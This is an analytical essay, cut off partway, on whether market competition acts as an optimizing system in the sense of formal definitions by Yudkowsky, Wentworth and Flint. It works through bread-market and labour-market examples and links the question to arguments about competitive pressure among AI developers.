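# Does competition optimize? Testing markets and industries against formal definitions of optimizing systems

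## Competition, equilibrium and drift: the background

Competition is rivalry for something that not every rival can have, such as a customer, a contract or a lead in some technology. Economists have long held that it leads to results none of the rivals intends. In 1776, Adam Smith described the "natural" price of a good as the point to which market prices keep "gravitating", whatever accidents hold them above or below it (quoted in HET Website's *Stability Theory*). Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) similarly argue that rivalry among AI developers and among states moves the world towards more automation and less caution, whatever the participants want, and so towards outcomes that hardly anyone would choose.

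*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers how societies might handle very rapid technological change, argues that even if automating society's functions leaves people no better off, competitive dynamics "might ensure it happens". *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that nobody has to plan this, because as AI systems prove useful, companies face more pressure to adopt them and states see more strategic need to develop them. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), competitive pressure between AI laboratories and between countries is already "selecting for" AI systems that are more agentic (more able to pursue goals on their own) and therefore more dangerous.

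Other works put conditions on the claim. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that competition undermines spending on safety when speed brings a decisive advantage, which leaves open what happens when it doesn't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that competition does not always reduce safety, since legal liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports expert opinion, which doesn't settle the question because the experts could be wrong. It is a Delphi study, in which 272 experts could see each other's comments and revise their answers. It treats competitive dynamics as a risk in its own right, and one participant revised their scores after concluding that quite severe harms trace back to it.

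If competition exerts a strong pull on laboratories, one that slows down to test its systems achieves little, because a rival takes its place or its own investors make it speed up again. The effort should then go into rules that bind every laboratory. If there is no such pull, one laboratory's restraint can last, and persuading laboratories one at a time is a sensible plan.

Social scientists call this kind of account an invisible-hand explanation. According to Vermeule (2010), in *The Invisible Hand in Legal and Political Theory*, such an explanation starts from what people want and believe and ends in a structured pattern of behaviour that none of them need intend. The pattern can be harmful, as in his example of the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource wear it out. He also says that such an explanation excludes random or chaotic behaviour, and AI-risk writers mostly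 assume that this condition is met. But an industry can change a great deal, and in one direction for years, without anything pulling it in that direction.

### Three processes under one word

"Competition" covers at least three processes, and evidence about one of them is not evidence about the others.

Price adjustment changes prices but not the sellers. A greengrocer with too many strawberries late on a Saturday cuts the price until they sell. The nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras made this a rule that the price rises when buyers want more than sellers offer and falls when they want less. HET Website traces his version to the Paris stock exchange, where a crier called out prices until the brokers' bids and offers matched. Most markets have no crier, and Fisher (1975), in *The Stability of General Equilibrium*, asked who changes the price if everyone in the model takes prices as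 given.

Selection among firms can change the makeup of an industry even when no firm changes how it operates. Suppose a town has three bakeries of equal size, which make a loaf for £1.00, £1.20 and £1.40. The average cost is £1.20. If the cheapest bakery grows to half the trade and the others shrink to 30% and 20%, the average falls to £1.14, though no bakery's costs have changed. The economist Friedrich Hayek described something close to this in a 1946 lecture, reprinted as FEE's *The Meaning of Competition* (2016). He said that in real life usually only one producer can make a given article at the lowest cost, and that another often overtakes it while it is still trying to extend its market.

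Imitation under pressure changes the members themselves. A shopkeeper who would rather close on Sundays opens because the shop across the road does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how more conscientious actors may adjust their attitudes downwards to keep up. Some laboratory evidence for this process comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which participants in a simulated race chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Their choices depended on the opponent's earlier choices and on who was ahead, and those who were behind leaned more towards Unsafe. The game's rules made Unsafe the faster option, and the experiment does not show whether real AI laboratories face the same rules.

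Each process needs its own test. For a price, one can observe what happens after a shock moves it from its usual level. A test of selection needs a comparison with luck, because some firms would grow and others fail even if cost made no difference. A test of imitation needs to vary the rival's behaviour. In practice, one process can occur without another. A market can clear every day while inefficient firms survive in it for decades, and laboratories can copy each other's shortcuts in an industry where no laboratory ever goes bankrupt. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses the phrase "selecting for", which could refer to buyers choosing among AI systems, investors choosing among laboratories, or laboratories copying whatever sells, and each of these would leave different evidence.

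### A ball in a valley and a ball on a table

A ball released on the side of a valley rolls down, overshoots a little, and comes to rest at the bottom. Its state at any moment is its position and speed. Rest at the bottom is an attractor, a state to which nearby states return. The basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the ball ends up there. A ball released beyond the ridge rolls into another valley, so the basin ends at the ridge. A kick from outside while the ball is rolling is a perturbation. The ball still comes to rest at the bottom unless the kick carries it over the ridge, in which case it settles in another valley.

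An attractor can also be a repeating set of states. Setterfield's *Stability in Economics* gives the example of regular fluctuations in national income. An economy that returns to the same cycle after a shock is stable in the same sense as one that returns to a point.

On a flat table with a bit of friction, the ball stays where it is put. If it is pushed ten centimetres to the left, it stays there, because nothing undoes the push. This is drift, which is change with no pull towards any state, so disturbances are not corrected. Drift can carry a system a long way. After a hundred one-centimetre pushes in random directions, the ball is typically about ten centimetres from its start, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of pushes. Someone who saw only the first and last positions might well conclude that the ball had been heading for a particular place. In the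 valley, the same pushes would leave it moving around near the bottom.

The ball can also illustrate selection if its position stands for a population's average, such as the average cost of a loaf in the town with three bakeries. Selection is the change in that average that happens because members with a certain trait grow or survive more than others. It acts like a slope, since low-cost bakeries grow faster and the average moves down. If a fire closes the cheapest bakery and the other two split its trade, the average jumps to £1.30. If cost doesn't affect which bakeries grow, nothing brings the average back down, just as nothing returns the ball to its old position on the flat table.

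Selection can push an average in one direction for as long as there are differences to act on, even if there is no level at which the average would settle and to which it would return after a disturbance. Evidence that competition favours less cautious firms is therefore not enough to show that it brings the industry to a low level of caution and holds it there, which is harder to find evidence for.

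### Why an equilibrium is not yet an attractor

Economists usually describe the outcome of competition as an equilibrium, a state in which nobody has an incentive to change anything. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is in equilibrium, but so is a ball balanced on top of a hill, which stays there if nothing touches it. HET Website uses these two examples to show that a state can meet the definition of equilibrium whether or not the system ever reaches it or returns to it after a disturbance.

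Two small labour markets illustrate the same point. In both towns, employers want 100 − w hours of work at a wage of w. Workers in the first town offer 4w hours, so they work more when the wage rises. Workers in the second offer 220 − 7w hours, because they work less as they get better off. Both markets are in equilibrium at a wage of 20, where employers want 80 hours and workers offer 80. If the wage rises to 21, employers want 79 hours. The first town's workers offer 84, so by Walras's rule the surplus of labour pushes the wage back towards 20. The second town's workers offer only 73, so the shortage pushes the wage up further.

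In general, if z(w) is the hours wanted minus the hours offered at wage w, and the wage changes at the rate dw/dt = z(w), then an equilibrium is any wage w* with z(w*) = 0. A small gap x between the wage and w* changes at a rate of about z′(w*) times x, where z′ is the slope of z. The gap shrinks if the slope is negative (−5 in the first town) and grows if it is positive (+6 in the second). An equilibrium can have a slope of either sign, because the definition only requires z to be zero there.

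With many goods the problem gets harder, because a change in one price shifts demand for the others. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, separated the question of whether equilibrium prices exist from the question of whether prices reach them. Economists had by then proved that equilibrium prices exist under suitable conditions, but how prices move from any other starting point depends on an extra assumption about adjustment, which the existence proof does not supply. The problem remains unresolved, and *Lecture 21*, course notes from the University of Pittsburgh, says there is no reason to believe that adjustment will converge to such an equilibrium. Fisher thought the neglect of this question embarrassing, since much economic advice rests on how efficient an equilibrium would be, which is odd "if there is no way to get there from here".

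He also distinguished two meanings of global stability that are easy to confuse. An equilibrium is globally stable if the system reaches it from every starting point. This is impossible when there is more than one equilibrium, because a system that starts at another equilibrium stays there. An adjustment process is globally stable if it reaches an equilibrium from every starting point, though which one may depend on where it starts. Similarly, in the case of AI, the claim that competition always settles in the same bad place is much stronger than the claim that it always settles somewhere.

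In real economies the equilibrium itself moves, because tastes and technology change while prices are still adjusting. Hayek argued that the long-term equilibrium of economic theory can never be reached in a changing world, and that a theory which assumes it leaves out competition altogether. Walras held that a continuous market always tends towards equilibrium without ever attaining it. Similarly, a ball in a bowl that someone keeps shaking may never rest at the bottom, though it is always pulled there. So we can't tell whether a market is pulled towards equilibrium just by checking whether it is there.

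Setterfield adds two cases that do count against a simple pull toward equilibrium. In the first, adjustment is so slow that the equilibrium moves before the system gets near it, so the equilibrium is a poor guide to what we will observe. In the second, the adjustment itself moves the equilibrium. For instance, a shortage may make people want a good more, and the price at which the market finally settles then depends on the route it took. Setterfield calls this path dependence.

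### Structural risk

Discussions of AI risk often sort harms into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division covers only the last step in a chain of causes. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which assumes that in many situations the level of risk would stay basically the same even if one agent behaved differently. Structural risk, in their sense, comes from the incentives and relations among actors, not from one actor's accident or misuse. They compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

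They thought that AI can change the situation decision-makers are in, and that the situation can also change how people build AI. If AI helped states find each other's hidden missile submarines, a state that feared losing its power to retaliate would be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in the fighting. The Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018 is an example of the second effect. The car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

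The Uber crash was also plainly an accident, so the categories overlap. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah took "structural" to suggest that no specific person or organization was in the wrong, a description that fits the crash badly. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that one could reserve the term for risks in which structural causes are especially important, though its boundaries would then be vague. It also equates a version of the idea with what the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which continues regardless of which agents carry out its steps.

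Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual is a weaker claim than saying that the level of risk is an attractor. If one of a hundred equal-sized firms doubles its spending on safety tests, the industry's average rises by 1 per cent. The level of risk barely changes, perhaps only because one firm in a hundred is small. The same would happen on the flat table, where there is no pull. Testing for a pull would mean moving the average noticeably and seeing whether it comes back, for example because customers leave the careful firms or because those firms give up. Risk can be insensitive to any single actor even if nothing restores it, and in that case a change made by twenty firms at once might last.

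### The 2011 forum discussion

People who write about AI risk have argued before about whether markets optimize. In 2011 a user of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, started a thread titled *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?* The user took it as agreed that evolution and human intelligence are optimization processes, and asked whether markets are a third kind or just a mixture of the other two.

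Almost every reply used a different test. One participant said yes, because markets solve the problems of production and distribution and learn from the past. Another thought the question strange, since people designed markets to distribute resources. A third asked what markets maximise and why that quantity should count as special.

The most careful reply denied that markets are a case of evolution, because evolutionary theory is about things that replicate and economics is about agents that trade. It still counted markets as a kind of optimization process because they produce highly nonrandom outcomes, and it cited theorems in which idealised traders "reach a Pareto-optimal result", meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. But the standard theorem proves only that a competitive equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, not that trading leads to one. The reply therefore assumed the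 step that Fisher had found missing.

Then someone claimed that the whole world, including water flowing downhill, is an optimization process because it maximizes entropy. An opponent answered that a quantity can keep rising without anything optimizing it. Even if a nation's output grows every year, "this economy optimizes output" is only an explanation that an observer has fitted to the trend. Another participant conceded that biologists do something similar when they infer an organism's fitness from its surviving offspring, but he defended the practice because the fitness of earlier generations helps to predict that of the next. For water he applied a different test, "retargetability", meaning that one can change the goal and the same mechanism will pursue the new one, as when a change of environment sends natural selection in a new direction. He would accept iron balls rolling on a table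 with adjustable magnets underneath, but not a river. Someone replied that this sounded like his own personal definition.

By then one commenter had noticed that people were using several different sets of criteria, and suggested that they "taboo" the word, the forum's term for replacing a word with what one means by it. Few did. Both sides accepted that water runs downhill, but no measurement of a river or a market could have changed either side's mind, because they had never agreed on what a system must do for the word to apply.

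## Choosing a definition of an optimizing system

The people in the 2011 discussion could have settled on a written test, because one had existed since 2008. AI safety researchers have since proposed others. A definition that is useful for markets must not require a mind that holds a goal, and it must be possible for a market to fail it.

### Yudkowsky's measure

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky ranks all possible outcomes by a preference ordering and finds the share f that are at least as good as the one that happened. The optimization power is −log₂ f bits, so each additional bit halves the share. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes gives f = 2/8, which is 2 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) calculates that an outcome matched by only one in a million has 19.9 bits.

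Some outcomes are more likely than others even when nothing is optimizing, so a simple count can mislead. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which compares several proposals, therefore replaces the share with a probability. The power of an outcome x is −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x), where P is a baseline distribution of the outcomes expected by default. Applying this measure to a market requires choosing both an ordering of outcomes and a baseline, since the market itself provides neither.

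Suppose a loaf in some town could sell at any whole number of pence from 51p to £2.50, 200 possible prices in all, and that it sells at £1.20. If we rank the prices by the buyers' preferences, the 70 prices up to £1.20 are at least as good as £1.20, and the result is log₂(200/70), or about 1.5 bits. If we rank them by the sellers' preferences, 131 prices are at least as good, which gives 0.6 bits. An economist might instead rank prices by how close they are to the price at which the bread just sells out. If that price is £1.20, only one price in 200 is as good, and the result is 7.6 bits. But nobody in the town has that preference, since the bakers want more money and the customers want cheaper bread.

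The market's behaviour may not fit any ordering. If chains displace family shops, discounters displace chains, and family shops displace discounters, no ranking of the three fits. Someone could also choose the ordering to suit the result. After thirty coin flips, for example, anyone could declare that the resulting string was the goal and claim 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that stating the goal shorten the whole description of what one observes. Stating the string as a goal takes 30 bits, as many as it saves, so the description gets no shorter. Similarly, "the goal was £1.20" takes 7.6 bits to state and saves 7.6. A rule that predicts the price of bread in a thousand towns from the cost of flour and wages could save far more bits than it takes to state.

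Choosing the baseline is harder still. Yudkowsky uses the probabilities that would hold without any optimization process. But bakers without rivals would still think about what to charge, so random prices are the wrong baseline for measuring what competition adds. If bakers without rivals would charge £1.20 or something equally good half the time, competition is credited with 1 bit. If they would do so one time in 200, it is credited with 7.6 bits. Few towns offer a way to find out how often they would. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that working out the default distribution is basically the entire problem, since it already contains the judgement of which outcomes are hard to reach.

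Even with both ingredients, the measure depends only on where the price ended up, so a law fixing the price at £1.20 would score as high as competition that led to the same price. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the metric doesn't account for the number of trials. If the bakers drew a new price from a hat every morning, they would hit £1.20 about once in 200 days, and on that day the town would score 7.6 bits.

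A high score is also weaker evidence of an optimizer than it seems, because its strength depends on how likely the outcome is with an optimizer compared with how likely it is without one. A third commenter pointed out that if we know any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries. Similarly, a price in the tenth of the range nearest the predicted level scores about 3.3 bits, but it is evidence against strong competition if strong competition would have brought the price much closer.

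### Wentworth's account

In 2021 the researcher John Wentworth proposed that to optimize a system is to reduce the number of bits needed to describe its state in a fixed code. A good code gives short descriptions to likely states, as Morse code gives the letter e a single dot. If a model assigns probability q(x) to a state x, the best code for that model uses −log₂ q(x) bits to describe x. In a code that suits a world where houses are common, a finished house has a shorter description than a pile of timber, so a crew that turns the timber into a house shortens the description of the site.

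Minimizing average description length is the same as maximizing expected utility. Take any utility function u over a finite set of states, and let q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all states, so that the probabilities add up to one. The description of x then takes log₂ Z − u(x) bits. Since Z is the same for every state, each extra unit of utility makes the description one bit shorter. A process that raises average utility therefore lowers average description length by the same amount, and vice versa.

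Those bits are a poor measure of how much optimization has taken place, because they depend on the scale of the utilities, which is arbitrary. Suppose three bread prices, £1.20, £1.30 and £1.40, have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Their descriptions take about 0.8, 1.8 and 2.8 bits, so a fall from £1.40 to £1.20 shortens the description by 2 bits. Doubling every utility leaves the preferences unchanged, even between gambles, but the same fall then shortens the description by 4 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this objection. It also tries to build utilities into Yudkowsky's measure by counting each utility from the worst outcome, so that the scale no longer matters. But adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can then make the score arbitrarily low.

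Wentworth's account does have an advantage for markets because, as he notes, it needs no separate optimizer. A system's state may simply change over time so that its description keeps getting shorter. The average description length is the sum of the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the state is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual probabilities are from the model's. A bread market could lower the entropy by making prices steadier and the divergence by bringing them closer to the level the model predicts.

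But someone has to choose the model first. A commenter on a related essay observed that, for any system, one can look up its long-run effects and then invent a code that gives exactly those effects the shortest descriptions. With such a code, any industry's history will look like optimization. Fixing the code beforehand prevents this, and for a market that amounts to naming in advance the outcome that competition supposedly brings about. A more direct check is then to disturb the market and see whether it returns to that outcome.

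### Flint's definition

Alex Flint, another AI safety researcher, proposed a definition in 2020 that centres on disturbances. One of his first examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess x, works out the slope of (x² − 2)² at that guess, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. If each step is 0.05 times the slope, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then about 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it will still end at the same answer, whereas most software would crash or print something wrong after a change like that.

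Flint calls a system an optimizing system if it tends to move from anywhere in a broad basin of attraction into a smaller target set, and still tends towards that set when perturbed. The system includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it. For the program, the system is a physical computer. For a bread market, it is the bakers, the customers, the bread and the rules of trade, so the definition can be applied without identifying which part of the market does the optimizing.

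It's easy to misjudge where the basin ends. Flint allows any number as the first guess, but a guess of −1 leads this program to −1.41, which also gives 2 when squared, and a guess of 0 never moves because the slope there is zero. If Flint can make this mistake about a few lines of arithmetic, a claim that an industry would reach the same outcome from any starting point needs a good deal of checking.

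The target set must be smaller than the basin, but Flint doesn't specify how much smaller. One commenter asked whether a system would still count if its target set had only one state fewer than the whole space. Under the definition as written, it would. If a price could start at any of 200 values and then avoided just one of them, the narrowing would be log₂(200/199), or about 0.007 bits. The possibility of such small narrowing is a reason to report its size along with the verdict. Another commenter noted that Flint never defines "evolve towards". Either the system must reach the target set, or the definition needs a measure of distance to determine whether the system is getting closer.

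No system stays at its target forever. A tree dies, and a sealed chamber with a tree in it ends up as a uniform gas. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or setting a time limit and asking only whether the system tends towards its target until then. A market test can do both, for example by assuming that courts keep enforcing contracts and by setting a limit of ten years.

#### Trees, billiard balls and satellites

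Flint's tree grows towards one of many possible full-size shapes, whether it starts as a seed or a half-grown trunk. If someone cuts off a branch, the final shape will be different, but the tree still reaches full size. It can even sprout again from the stump. The tree can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Even the DNA isn't a separate optimizer, because a strand of it does nothing without the cell around it, and damage to the copy in one cell hardly affects the tree.

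A market that resembled the tree could lose its largest bakery and, after some months, return to the same bread price with a different set of shops. The target set would specify the price but not which shops sell the bread. The claim that the price recovers is weaker than the claim that the same firms always win, and it is easier to support.

Billiard balls rolling on a table also settle eventually, because friction stops them. Flint says they are not an optimizing system, because if someone moves one ball while the others are rolling, they all come to rest in different places. An industry would resemble the table if it always settled down eventually but every accident along the way changed the result. But Flint's conclusion holds only if the target set specifies where the balls stop. If the target set is simply "all the balls at rest", the table reaches it from nearly every start and after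 nearly every nudge. Similarly, we can't infer how much caution an industry will end up with from the claim that competition always settles somewhere.

The satellite is more orderly, but a small push gives it a slightly different orbit, and, like a ball on a flat table, it has no tendency to return to where it was. Later in the essay, Flint uses a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a repeating path to which a disturbed system returns. This contradicts his earlier account, which is correct. An industry could also show the same orderly pattern for years and have nothing that would restore it after a shock.

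#### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint grades optimizing systems in three ways. One is robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how large they can be, while it still heads for its target. A self-driving car copes if someone moves it to another street, but not if someone scrambles its computer's memory. If a robot in the valley has the job of getting the ball to the bottom, the system also copes with a fence halfway down, because the robot can lift the ball over it. Markets contain people who can work around obstacles too, such as a baker who finds another road to the mill when a flood closes the usual one. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree, from the ball alone to the ball with a clever robot.

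The robot also adds new ways to break the system, since one cut wire can stop it. Likewise, a bread market that can withstand a bad harvest might stop working if its payment system failed for a month.

Duality is the extent to which one can distinguish the part of a system that optimizes from the part it acts on. It is high for a robot that moves a vase and low for a tree. A bread market is closer to the tree, because each baker reacts to prices that the other bakers help set. A stock exchange where a crier adjusts the price is closer to the robot. Duality doesn't affect whether a market is an optimizing system, but it does affect how one can intervene. One can switch off the robot and leave the vase where it is, but a tree has no separate optimizing part to switch off.

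Retargetability also came up in the 2011 discussion, but Flint requires that a tiny physical change can give the system a new target, which it then reaches just as reliably. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot move the vase to a different shelf. No such change makes a ball roll to a different place, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells at once.

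Some markets look retargetable. In the labour market where employers want 100 − w hours at a wage of w and workers offer 4w, the wage returns to 20 after a shock. If the government charges employers 5 for each hour, they want only 95 − w hours, so the wage settles at 19 and returns there just as reliably after a shock. Only one number in a law has changed, but the law works because inspectors and accountants all over the country act on it. In Flint's terms, that looks more like editing the DNA in every cell of an organism than changing a few cells of a computer's memory.

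### Taking the optimizer away

Many other definitions depend on what would happen without the supposed optimizer. Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, argued against the idea that a system optimizes some quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. Water in a bottle would probably spill or evaporate without the cap, so by that definition the cap optimizes for water in the bottle, even though it is only a rigid object.

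Filan concedes that this example is not a counterexample to Yudkowsky's own definition, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes the cap more simply than any goal does. He therefore adds a second example, his liver, which is hard to describe. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine what else a liver could do to raise his bank balance much. Still, it is absurd to say the liver is optimizing his bank balance.

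Flint replies by looking at the whole system in each case. The water ends up inside the bottle only if it is already there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. And if someone moves a drop outside, it doesn't come back. In the liver example, a person who works to earn money, together with the economy around them, may well be an optimizing system. The liver is necessary for that system, as a fuel pump is for a car, but Flint thinks the question of whether the liver is the part that optimizes has no answer in general.

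Like a bottle cap, an industry can hold an outcome steady without being an optimizing system. Suppose a city issues 100 taxi licences and never replaces one that lapses. The number of taxis may stay at 100 for years, but if ten drivers retire and their licences lapse, it drops to 90 and stays there.

*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* gives an example of the opposite failure. Filan imagines playing the board game Go and choosing his moves well, unaware that the master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so a definition based on absence doesn't count him as optimizing to win, although he plainly is. Filan thinks Flint's definition classifies this case correctly.

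Redundancy matters for competition because rival firms can replace one another. If a bakery closes and the one across the road takes its customers, the price hardly changes. Someone who tested the market by removing firms one at a time might conclude that no firm helps keep the price down. Under Flint's definition, the replacement of one bakery by another counts as part of how the system recovers.

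Filan would like a different kind of definition, based on a system's internal workings, so that people could tell from a program's code whether it optimizes before running it. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that to the best of his knowledge nobody had developed one. This gap is serious for anyone deciding whether to run a program, but less serious for studying markets, which are already running and have a history to examine.

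### Is it just an attractor?

A reviewer of Flint's essay argued that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system that moves to the target from anywhere in the basin will still do so after a perturbation that leaves it in the basin. Without the clause, the reviewer said, the definition is just the existing mathematical definition of an attractor. Flint had said much the same about attractors.

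The logic is right as long as the description of the state includes everything the perturbation changes. Flint's examples don't always meet this condition. He describes the ball in the valley by its position and speed, then considers turning it into a cube, which no position or speed can represent. Similarly, if we describe a market only by its price, a sudden jump in the price is a move within the basin, but a new licensing law may change the basin itself. The perturbation clause is also useful as a source of evidence, because nobody can start a real industry from many different states, and shocks are often the only way to learn whether it would return from states it doesn't normally visit.

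The same reviewer also objected more generally that an agent, unlike Flint's optimizing systems, can learn. It can steer towards its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Ignoring this difference would make pandemics and runaway global warming "optimization risks" too, although they need quite different remedies from AI. Passing Flint's test therefore doesn't show that a market learns, plans or intends anything, since a ball in a valley also passes.

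Some readers wanted to exclude such simple cases. One asked about a metal bar, whose temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern of hot and cold. Flint had excluded a similar case, the universe drifting towards maximum disorder, because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are disordered, so the target set is hardly smaller than the basin. Whether this reasoning also excludes the bar depends on whether one counts arrangements of atoms or patterns of temperature.

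*Defining optimization* says that members of Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, tend to accept the awkward result that attractors count as optimizers, and see agents as the more interesting class. It also says that optimizing systems currently have no accepted formal definition, though people tend to feel they know one when they see it. Even a good definition may not let anyone decide a real case, so the group also looks for practical methods that rely on approximations.

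Counting attractors as optimizing systems does little harm here, because even the simplest attractor could undo one laboratory's restraint. The term "optimizing system" can mislead readers into imagining a hidden intelligence, but stating each time which disturbances the system corrects prevents this.

### Systems that never arrive

Flint's definition seems to fail for a system whose goal can always be pursued further. One commenter imagined wanting to travel as fast as possible. Whatever speed he reached, he would try to go faster, so no set of speeds is the target. Flint met the same difficulty with a person who works to earn money. He admitted that a bank balance has no upper limit, but still called the system an optimizing system.

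Many claims about competition describe a trend with no stated end point, such as that it makes goods cheaper and cheaper or AI systems more and more capable. Dovetail's *Optimization* allows for such cases by defining an optimizing system as one whose path through its possible states goes up a given ordering, with no final state required. This condition is very easy to meet. If a hundred industries change purely by chance, about half of them will be higher on any given scale after ten years than they were at the start, and all of those would count as having optimized for it. The definition therefore needs a further check, which a disturbance can provide.

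One can usually restate an endless claim so that Flint's definition applies. Someone who thinks that competition makes bread ever cheaper to produce can name a threshold, such as £1.00 a loaf within ten years, and treat all costs below it as the target set. The target can also be a rate. If costs normally fall by 2 to 3 per cent a year, one can check whether the rate returns to that range after a disruption such as a fire at the flour mill. An industry under steady pressure to cut costs should pass either test. An industry whose costs drift without direction may cross the threshold by luck, but if a disruption then pushed its costs back above the threshold, they would probably not return below it in time.

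A related objection is that optimization need not take time. Some problems can be solved in a single calculation, without improving a guess step by step, and then there is no path from a basin to a target. Flint accepted that his definition departs from ordinary usage in this case. He replied that an error introduced halfway through such a calculation spreads and grows, whereas a method of repeated improvement shrinks it back to zero. Some markets work by a single calculation. In a sealed-bid auction, an official collects the bids and computes one price. If a clerk misreads a bid, the price comes out wrong, and nothing within that auction corrects it. Walras's crier, by contrast, would recover from a wrong starting price if the market is stable. The auction may find an excellent price every time and still fail Flint's definition. Someone interested in how well a market allocates goods might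 find that perverse, but the definition is right for asking whether an outcome would survive interference.

### The choice for markets

Flint's definition is better than Yudkowsky's or Wentworth's for deciding whether a competitive process is an optimizing system. It doesn't require a preference ordering, which a market doesn't have, or an estimate of what would happen without optimization. A market can also clearly fail to meet it, either by staying where a shock has put it or by ending up somewhere different after each shock. Yudkowsky's measure would count a price fixed by law as optimization, and Wentworth's measure in bits changes when someone merely rescales the utilities.

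The definition gives only a yes or no, so we also need a measure of degree. The simplest is the number of bits of narrowing, which is log₂(size of the basin / size of the target set). Suppose a loaf that starts at any of the 128 prices from 81p to £2.08 ends up at one of the 4 prices from £1.19 to £1.22. The narrowing is log₂(128/4) = 5 bits. Counting in halfpennies doubles both sets and leaves the answer at 5, though adding irrelevant details to the description can change it. The formula uses a logarithm, as Yudkowsky's measure does, but it compares two sets of states that we can look for in the market's behaviour, so nobody has to say which prices are good.

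The number of bits by which a market narrows does not measure its speed or robustness. A market that narrows by 5 bits scores 5 whether it takes ten weeks, an average of half a bit a week, or ten years. Dovetail uses "optimization power" for the rate, whereas Yudkowsky uses it for the total. The score does not show whether the price would also recover from a flour shortage or a change in the law, so one has to list the disturbances separately.

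An observer has to decide whether a market is an optimizing system before measuring how much it optimizes. Someone who saw bakers charge 128 different prices one year and 4 the next could calculate 5 bits of optimization, even if the prices bunched together because the bakers copied an old price list. Those 4 prices are a target set only if prices return to them after someone pushes them away. Otherwise, the 5 bits measure just how much the prices happened to change.

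## Fixing the terms of the test in advance

To check whether prices return after a push, an observer has to decide which prices to watch, what counts as a push and how long to wait. Flint's definition leaves these decisions open, and someone who makes them after seeing the results can reach almost any conclusion.

Ecologists had the same trouble when arguing about whether ecosystems are stable. In *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, Grimm and Wissel (1997) collected 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts and concluded that the word "stability" is too ambiguous to use on its own. They distinguished between staying much the same, returning after a temporary disturbance, and lasting through time. Flint's definition concerns the ability to return, which the city with lapsing taxi licences lacks.

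Grimm and Wissel also wrote that a claim about stability should specify the variable, the level of description, the reference state, the disturbance, and the scales of space and time. A test of markets needs a similar list and some way to rule out luck.

### Six choices

Before looking at outcomes, the observer should write down the system boundary, the configuration space (all the states the system could be in, at a stated level of detail), the target set, the kinds and sizes of perturbation, and the time horizon. The observer should also specify in advance a comparison process, which is a model without competitive pressure.

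#### System boundary

Suppose the price of bread jumps by 40p and falls back three months later, after the town council threatens the bakers with a price cap. If the system includes the council, then the system has recovered. Otherwise, the threat was a second perturbation, and we can learn little about competition from the fall in price.

Customers belong inside the system, because without them the bakers have nothing to compete for. Courts can usually stay in the background, assuming they keep enforcing contracts. Regulators are harder to place. Leaving them out limits the claim to rivalry, but if bakers lobby the council, the description omits part of what moves the price. The observer can run the test both ways if both versions are written down beforehand. If the result depends on whether the system includes the council, the claim should be about the bakers and the council together.

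#### Configuration space

The description of the market needs to include the variables the claim is about and whatever else determines what happens next. If it includes only price, a market where a loaf returns to £1.20 but is a quarter smaller will seem to have recovered. But the market will never return to an earlier state if the description includes every baker's recipe and staff rota, so it will automatically fail the test.

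A description may leave out too much if the same state keeps leading to different results. If the price of bread rises from £1.20 one month and falls from £1.20 in another, the description may be missing the bakers' stocks of flour or their plans.

The number of bits depends on the choice of scale. Dovetail notes that measuring changes in bits requires a probability measure over the states, a rule that assigns a weight to each group of states. Suppose the cost of making some component could lie anywhere from £1 to £64, and competition narrows it to between £2 and £4. If every pound has equal weight, the narrowing is log₂(63/2), or about 5 bits. If every doubling has equal weight, the full range covers six doublings and the narrowed range covers one, so the narrowing is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Both answers are valid, so the observer has to choose a scale before knowing which one would favour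 the claim.

#### Target set

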